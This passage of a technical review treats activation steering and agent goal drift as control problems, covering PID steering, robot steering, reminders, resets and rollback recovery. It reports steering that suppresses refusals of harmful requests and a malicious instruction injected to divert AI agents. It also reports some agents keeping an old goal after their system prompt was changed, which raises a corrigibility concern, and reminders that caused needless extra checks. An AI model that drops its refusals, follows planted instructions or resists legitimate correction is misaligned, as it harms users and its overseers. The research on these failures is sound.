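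Suppose the boundary is 0 and honest responses average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The jump target is then 4.6. A clearly dishonest token at −0.6 moves to 4.6 under the jump method and to 4.2 under the mirror method. A neutral token at −0.05 also moves to 4.6 under the jump method, but only to 0.35 under the mirror method.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The honesty and compassion scores, out of 100, come from tests in which the model was instructed to deceive or be dismissive. The MMLU scores show how much the same steering reduced the model's capability.

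| Steering | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Constant | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Jump | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Honesty steering with the jump method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points because neutral text lay below the boundary. A constant push with about the same effect on honesty lowered it by 13 points. The mirror method used the same boundary but lowered the score by only 3 points, because a proportional correction changes tokens just below the boundary very little.

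The mirror method also had less effect on honesty, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. The comparison is fairer on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, where honest answers rose from 53.6% to 75.5% with the mirror method and to 77.1% with constant steering. The mirror method achieved nearly the same improvement with about a quarter of the loss on MMLU. This is the closest test so far of the hypothesis that a conditional pull reduces task performance less than a constant one when both prevent the same amount of unwanted behaviour.

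The boundary was probably in the wrong place because the classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest responses. A boundary that separates those two groups well can still leave neutral text on either side. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the jump method preserved capability even under honesty steering. A developer therefore has to measure where neutral text lies in each model before trusting the boundary.

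Conditional steering also produced less repetition than constant steering in long conversations. Under constant compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, and the text became less coherent. Repetition rose less with the jump method and stayed stable with the mirror method. Because steered text stays in the context, a small loss of quality in the first response can grow in later ones.

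A threshold that suits one kind of ordinary text may also be wrong for another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the Assistant Axis for Qwen in 31 languages and compared each language's average default activity with the English threshold. Only the English average was above the threshold, so capping would raise this average in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web.

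Yoo and colleagues measured positions on the axis but not the capability of a capped model, so how much capping reduces capability in those languages is unknown. They suggest that each language may need its own threshold. That would reduce interference with ordinary text, but it could also remove a useful correction. Models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text, perhaps partly because their default position is low, and a threshold lowered to match would leave that position uncorrected.

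The direction also varies with language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis (1 means the same direction) ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. But in tests of constant steering toward the assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one lowered the rate of harmful help by at most about 2 points where the difference was statistically clear. An English direction may therefore work acceptably in languages where an English threshold does not.

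### Proportional, integral and derivative action

The PID controller, the most common feedback controller in industry, adds up three corrections. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error.

The heated room from the beginning shows what each term does. Nine tenths of a temperature deviation $y$ remains after a minute, and an open window now removes one degree per minute:

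$$y(t+1) = 0.9\,y(t) + u(t) - 1.$$

The error is $-y$. Proportional control with a gain of 0.4 gives $u = -0.4\,y$, so the room settles where $y = 0.5\,y - 1$, or $y = -2$, which is two degrees too cold. An offset remains because the heater's output is zero when the error is zero. Doubling the gain reduces the offset to 1.1 degrees.

An integral term can supply the missing heat. It grows while the room is too cold and holds its value once the error is zero. The table shows the deviation in degrees when the integral and derivative gains are both 0.3 and the room starts at the right temperature.

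| Minute | Proportional | With integral | With integral and derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.20 |
| 4 | −1.88 | −0.98 | −0.95 |
| 6 | −1.97 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| 8 | −1.99 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 9 | −2.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Eventually | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The integral term removes the offset but temporarily makes the room too warm, because the sum of past errors is still large when the temperature first reaches its target. The derivative term reduces the heating while the temperature is rising quickly, which lowers the overshoot from 0.84 to 0.60 degrees.

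### PID control across a model's layers

Nguyen and colleagues, who treat a model's layers as successive moments in time, call their full controller PID Steering. If $r(k)$ is the error at layer $k$, the average difference in activations, the steering vector is

$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i\sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,[r(k) - r(k-1)].$$

Ordinary steering uses only the first term, and they prove that this leaves an offset. A version with single numbers instead of vectors shows why. Suppose each layer passes on a fraction $a$ of the difference that remains after steering and adds a constant disturbance $w$:

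$$e(k+1) = a\,[e(k) - u(k)] + w.$$

With proportional control, $u = K_p e$, the error settles at $w/(1 - a(1-K_p))$. For $a = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, the error settles at 0.2 when $K_p = 0.5$ and at 0.125 when $K_p = 0.8$. With an integral term, the sum of past errors keeps growing until the term cancels the disturbance. In a real model, which has thousands of dimensions, the term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that steering at the preceding layer can reach.

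The result describes where the error settles after many layers, and a model may have too few layers for that to happen. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32. To illustrate the proof, Nguyen and colleagues plotted how much of the initial error remained at each layer of a random, untrained network with 150 layers and of a trained three-billion-parameter model. With proportional steering, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed this offset but caused a large overshoot, which adding the derivative term reduced. They measured the overshoot from layer to layer, not in the text that a model writes.

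In practice, the gains were modest. The table compares PID with a proportional method that also recomputes the error after steering each layer. It shows the share of toxic responses, the MMLU score, and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

| Model | Steering | Toxic responses | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.2% | 53.1 | 14.0 |
| | Proportional | 0.7% | 51.8 | 14.9 |
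| | PID | 0.5% | 51.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.8% | 65.3 | 9.1 |
| | Proportional | 1.2% | 64.2 | 9.8 |
| | PID | 0.7% | 64.5 | 9.6 |

PID had the lowest toxicity in both models, but the difference from the proportional method was within the variation between runs. PID reduced capability slightly more in Gemma and slightly less in Llama.

A second experiment measured how well steering could suppress refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, PID succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the usual average-difference vector, and lowered the score on a mathematics test by 1.2 points instead of 3.1. Across five models, the average loss on that test was 1.7 points with PID and 2.8 with the usual vector, though PID did worse in Gemma 2 9B. The test has only about 100 questions, so these differences amount to one or two answers.

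PID Steering computes its vectors in advance, so with simple addition it still pushes on text that needs no correction. The integral term may make the push more accurate on average, but it does not create a dead zone.

The integral term can also make the results less stable. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the three gains, a strong integral term worked poorly in some combinations with a weak proportional term, and a small derivative term made the results steady again. They attribute the failures to oscillation, but their comparison of gains reports only final scores, which don't show oscillation directly.

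### Steering robots with a varying strength

Live feedback requires something to measure while the model runs. This is easier for a robot than for a conversation, because a program can read the arm's height or speed directly. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests a method called CTRL-STEER on OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion parameters. The researchers selected ten internal units associated with motion. Earlier fixed steering set the activity of such units to a constant, such as 20. CTRL-STEER recalculates the value at every time step from the difference between the measured height or speed and a target.

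In simulation, strong fixed steering sometimes made the arm move abruptly. It knocked over nearby objects when steered for speed, and it jerked upward and dropped what it was holding when steered for height. The next table averages the results over four groups of tasks. The learned controller is a second version of CTRL-STEER, trained with reinforcement learning separately for each task.

| Steering | Success, height steering | Average height | Success, speed steering | Average speed |
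|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | under 2% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

PID feedback avoided the collapse in task success, but so did weak fixed steering. PID also left average height and speed almost unchanged, so the table doesn't show that it achieved the same steering with less harm to task success. Averages can miss brief effects because the arm spends much of its time low or still while it grasps objects, but PID did not raise peak speed either. Fixed steering at 20 raised peak speed by about 1 cm/s.

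A second set of pick-and-place tasks gives better evidence. Without steering, the robot succeeded 40% of the time. PID raised a measure of how high the arm stayed, and for how long, from 39.2 to 47.3, almost as much as fixed steering at 20 (48.0). The robot succeeded 46% of the time with PID and only 12.5% with fixed steering. For speed, PID achieved about a quarter of the increase that fixed steering did, and the robot succeeded 45.8% of the time with PID and 14.9% with fixed steering. These tasks had no comparison with a weaker fixed setting, which might have offered a similar compromise.

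The learned controller's success rates are harder to attribute to feedback. Its training rewarded completed tasks as well as height or speed, so it could learn to help with the task or to stop steering when steering interfered with it.

The paper argues that fixed steering often causes overcorrection and oscillation, but its results tables report height, speed and task success. Its evidence of abrupt movements comes from individual examples. To test for oscillation, researchers would need to run the same controller at several gains, record the arm's position over time, and count how often it swings past its target.

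### Memory and wind-up

An integral term also gives a model with fixed weights a memory outside its context, which it would otherwise lack. This memory can cause one problem that engineers call wind-up, in which a controller keeps adding up errors after it has reached the limit of what it can do.

Suppose the room's heater can add at most 0.5 degrees per minute. If the window stays open for an hour, the room ends up almost five degrees too cold despite full heating, and the sum of errors reaches about 250. After the window closes, that sum falls only while the room is above the target. The PID controller therefore keeps the heater at full power for more than another hour, and the room becomes almost five degrees too warm.

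CTRL-STEER meets some of the conditions for wind-up. It limits its steering value to between 0 and 20, and its targets, such as a speed of 30 cm/s, are higher than anything the unsteered robot reached. Unless steering brings the arm to the target value, the error never changes sign and the summed error can only grow. With the published gains of 4 for the proportional term and 0.5 for the integral term, a constant error of 1 would bring the steering value to 20 after 32 steps. The controller would then be the same as the fixed steering that made most attempts fail.

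The success rates suggest that this seldom happened, perhaps because the controller uses a horizon of 20 steps. If the horizon also limits the sum, the same error would bring the value to no more than 14. Engineers often prevent wind-up more directly, by pausing the sum while the output is at its limit. PID Steering is less prone to wind-up because its sum covers only the model's layers. A controller that added up errors over a whole conversation would need such a safeguard, because after a long stretch of unusual but legitimate text, it could keep steering strongly even once the conversation had returned to normal.

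## Does reminding an agent of its original goal help or hurt the task?

Reminders tend to help when the goal is still right and the agent has stopped using something it needs for its next action. They can hurt when they repeat a plan that is incomplete or out of date. Deleting the agent's history is a stronger correction, but it also deletes what the agent has learned about the task.

### How an agent drifts while its weights stay fixed

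An agent works in a loop. At each step, the model reads the goal and everything that has happened so far, then chooses an action. A program adds the action and its result to the text the model reads at the next step, so a mistake at step 5 becomes part of the input at step 6. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a few actions that serve the wrong aim can make more of them likely.

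The goal also takes up a smaller share of the context as the context grows. A 200-token instruction fills 10% of a 2,000-token context but only 0.4% of a 50,000-token one. A model can still give those tokens a lot of weight, but they compete with more text.

Unlike parameter drift in a controller, this drift doesn't change any stored parameters, and restarting the agent with the original prompt removes it. It is also broader than the persona drift that activation capping corrects, because an agent can keep its usual manner and still pursue the wrong goal.

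### Does divergence settle at an equilibrium?

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off by itself, and at a lower level with reminders. They measured drift as the KL divergence from GPT-4.1, which received the user's original goal and the conversation so far.

One experiment was an eight-turn rewriting task. The model had to keep to three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and received reminders at turns 4 and 7. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the customer's profile, goal and conversation.

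| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Judge score, no reminders | Judge score, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

τ-Bench has criteria for task success, but Dongre and colleagues report no success rate. The scores show that the simulated customers stayed closer to their instructions, which is what a reminder of those instructions should achieve. In the rewriting task, the measure even counts following the user's newer requests as drift.

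They estimated the equilibrium by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence, $D_{t+1} - D_t$, as a function of $D_t$, and finding the level at which the line predicts no change. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this estimate fell from 20.4 without reminders to 17.6 with them. They took the downward slopes, and correlations they describe as below −0.7, as evidence of a restoring force.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that pure noise would look the same. Suppose each $D_t$ is an independent draw around a fixed mean, with variance $s^2$. The change $D_{t+1} - D_t$ then has variance $2s^2$, and its covariance with $D_t$ is $-s^2$, so

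$$\mathrm{corr}(D_t,\; D_{t+1}-D_t) = \frac{-s^2}{\sqrt{s^2\cdot 2s^2}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx -0.71.$$

An unusually high value tends to be followed by a fall simply because most values are lower. If the values were independent noise, the fitted slope would be −1 and the line would explain half of the variance. Dongre and colleagues used rank correlations, which would be about −0.69 for normally distributed noise.

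| Series | Slope | Variance explained | Rank correlation | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | −1 | 50% | −0.69 | The mean |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 49% | −0.32 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | 63% | −0.89 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 49% | −0.75 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.01 | 28% | −0.54 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 72% | −0.89 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.44 | 54% | −0.82 | 17.6 |

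Two of the six correlations are weaker than −0.7. All six match values that a rank correlation can take with seven pairs of numbers, the number a single eight-turn series provides. Chance has a large effect in so short a series. Even a random walk, which has no restoring force, would typically give a fitted slope of about −0.6.

The estimated equilibria are also unreliable. The one for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose with reminders. The slope of −2.44 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, taken literally, would multiply each deviation by −1.44 at the next turn, so the divergence would swing more widely each turn and never settle at 17.6. The fall in that model's estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 may reflect a lower average divergence, but it is weak evidence that reminders moved the equilibrium itself.

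A better analysis would test across many conversations whether unusually high divergence at one turn predicts high divergence at the next. It would have to account for some conversations being harder throughout, because lasting differences between conversations can be mistaken for divergence carrying over from one turn to the next.

An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could copy a conversation, replace one response in the copy with an off-goal one, and continue each version several times. If the copy's extra divergence shrinks over a few turns, a restoring force is pulling the model back. If it disappears at once, divergence at one turn has little effect on the next. If it persists or grows, the model is drifting.

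Not every measure of drift levels off. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four language models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54 and was still falling at the end. The score measures how faithfully a model plays its role, not its distance from another model, so both results can be true.

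### Drift taken over from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the copying experiment by giving models a history in which another agent had already drifted. The agents managed a simulated investment fund. The developer's instructions in the system prompt were to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging the agents to protect the environment. If an agent invested the whole budget, its drift score was the share of the money in stocks that served the wrong goal.

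Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed little or no drift. Each newer model then took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Of the models tested, only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. Whether a restoring force exists therefore seems to depend on the model.

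Whether a model recovers from drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, nearly all the models recovered after taking over a run that had drifted from its goal. All takeovers in the trading test began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different history might have given other results.

Some models made mistakes while still following the goal. In a variant where the goal changed from low emissions to profit partway through, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. A reminder to maximise profit might not have helped, because they were already investing with that goal. A more explicit prompt, which stated that the budget included stocks already held, did help GPT-5-mini in the original test.

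Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept legitimate correction. They add that deceptive agents can currently do less harm because they cannot hold a goal for long.

The researchers' tests give mixed evidence. When they rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, GPT-5.1 adopted the new goal, although it had resisted drift best. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. But when a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Following the system prompt is desirable if the user has no authority to change the goal. If the user does have that authority, it is the problem the researchers fear, and reminders of the original goal would probably make it worse.

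### How often to remind, and of what

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on task success. A second model monitored the agent, kept notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, and decided before each step whether to add a reminder. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, success rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, success rose by only about 2.5 points on each set of tasks.

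They also compared several ways of using the notes on the customer-service tasks.

| Method | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All 278 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Reminder when judged useful | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| All notes at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
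| Advice without stored notes | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The agent solved 171 tasks when reminded at every step and 170 when reminded selectively, so constant correction did not measurably hurt performance here. Wu and colleagues prefer selective reminding because it does better when each domain counts equally, but its lead on airline tasks is three conversations. Showing the agent all the notes was less effective than a short reminder of what mattered.

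Reminders can also reduce success. With advice but no notes, the agent solved three fewer airline tasks than it did with no advice. On another set of tasks, reminders from a small model that wasn't trained to give them lowered the average reward from 0.709 to 0.693. In the runs that Wu and colleagues inspected, harmful reminders presented guesses as facts or raised needless concerns that led to extra checks.

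Leins and colleagues also found that content mattered more than timing. Repeating the full role description slowed the loss of character by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. When a monitoring model wrote instructions about the specific behaviours that had changed, the loss slowed by 87%. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the monitor worked from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to score the result.

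Reminders triggered by measured drift did no better than reminders on a fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trigger responds late because drift has to grow before it reaches the threshold. Their threshold was also so easy to cross that the triggered versions usually reminded the model at least as often as the fixed schedule.

Under the schedule, the score alternately fell and rose. With the full role description, it fell by an average of 5.2 points over intervals without a reminder and rose by 0.8 over intervals with one. These swings came from the timing of the reminders, each of which stayed in the context for only one reply, rather than from overshoot. The overall decline was only slightly smaller with five reminders than with three.

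The effect of a single reminder may not last, even when the reminder is exact. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to keep count of messages while irrelevant text interrupted them at every step. After one reminder of the correct count, 8 of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

The best frequency for reminders varies by model. *Omni-Life* (2026) tested assistants that watch live video and must speak up when a certain event occurs. Periodic reminders helped four of the five models catch more events, but some did better with a reminder every second and others with one every five seconds. Part of the benefit may come from the interruption itself, because each reminder is a new message that can prompt a response.

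### When the original plan has become wrong

Repeating a plan strengthens its influence, whether or not the plan is good. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standard plan for fixing software bugs: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the result. Repeating the plan every five steps helped the agents fix more bugs.

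Leaving out the reproduction or checking step often did more harm than giving no plan. The size of the effect is uncertain for DeepSeek-R1 because many of its runs failed when it wrote commands in the wrong format.

The standard plan was wrong for some bugs. For each of the four models, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed only without a plan. In many such cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Reminders of a faulty plan would presumably prolong such loops, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

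Agents also struggle to abandon a plan that used to work. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept the goal the same but changed the environment so that a previously successful approach stopped working. Agents often saw evidence of the change but did not revise their approach. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents that knew the current date still revived expired plans from their notes.

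A reminder to check the facts can correct this when a reminder of the plan cannot. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose earlier experience with an online service had become outdated. A notice that the service had changed raised success only to 50%. When an instruction to read the documentation first was in the system prompt, only 4% of agents followed it on the final task, and 29% succeeded. When it was at the end of the task message, every agent followed it, and 99% succeeded.

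The same instruction helped little when the documentation lacked the answer, and agents succeeded only 25% of the time. When the old experience was still valid, the instruction raised model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and input text by 40%. Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch worked better with incomplete documentation, raising success to 69%.

Updating a plan is like moving a reference value. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that web agents succeeded substantially more often after exploring a site and revising their plan once. The revised plans were less like human planners' plans than the originals were, so closeness to a sensible initial plan was a poor guide to success.

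### Resetting the agent

A reset removes misleading history instead of adding text to counter it. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) treats repeated resets as separate attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. But each attempt has fewer steps, and none can use evidence from the others.

That loss can outweigh the benefit. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work in which coding agents did better by continuing than by restarting with the same computing budget. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that long coding sessions changed a model's manner but also made its tool use more accurate when it continued the same task. They attribute the improvement to the task information in the history. One short exchange restored the model's usual manner without a restart.

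*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports that resetting the code environment during data analysis helped on tasks where agents had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where they had been doing well. Some of that pattern would appear even if resets had no effect, because the researchers grouped tasks by accuracy without a reset. Where that accuracy was low by bad luck, agents will tend to score higher on any second run.

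A more selective approach returns the agent to the last point before it went wrong. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*. The model works backwards through the agent's steps from a suspected point of drift, looking for actions that changed anything outside the conversation. If it finds none, it rolls the conversation back. Otherwise it calls in a human, because deleting messages would not reverse an outside action such as a payment.

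They tested it on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, after inserting a malicious instruction that diverted the agent.

| Condition, with GPT-4o as the agent | Task completion |
|---|---|
| No drift | 35.3% |
| Drift, no recovery | 0% |
| Drift, recovery by the small model before training | 0% |
| Drift, recovery by the trained small model | 27.5% |
| Drift, recovery by GPT-4o | 32.5% |

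In a second test, the instruction remained somewhere the agent would read again, such as a mailbox, so the small model also had to add a warning for the agent. GPT-4o completed 35.0% of tasks, compared with 42.5% without drift. The weaker GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning and completed only 7.5%, compared with 20% without drift.

El Hamraoui and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They tested recovery only on runs that had drifted, and the suspected starting point came from outside the system. They also left out tasks in which the small model wrongly called in a human.

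False alarms could matter a great deal if drift is rare. Suppose 5% of runs drift, the detector catches them all, and a needless rollback lowers a healthy run's chance of success from 35.3% to 27.5%. Recovery then adds about 1.4 percentage points to overall success, but false alarms cancel this gain once they affect about 19% of healthy runs. If only 1% of runs drift, false alarms in about 4% of healthy runs cancel the gain, or in less than 1% if each false alarm ends the run instead of rolling it back.
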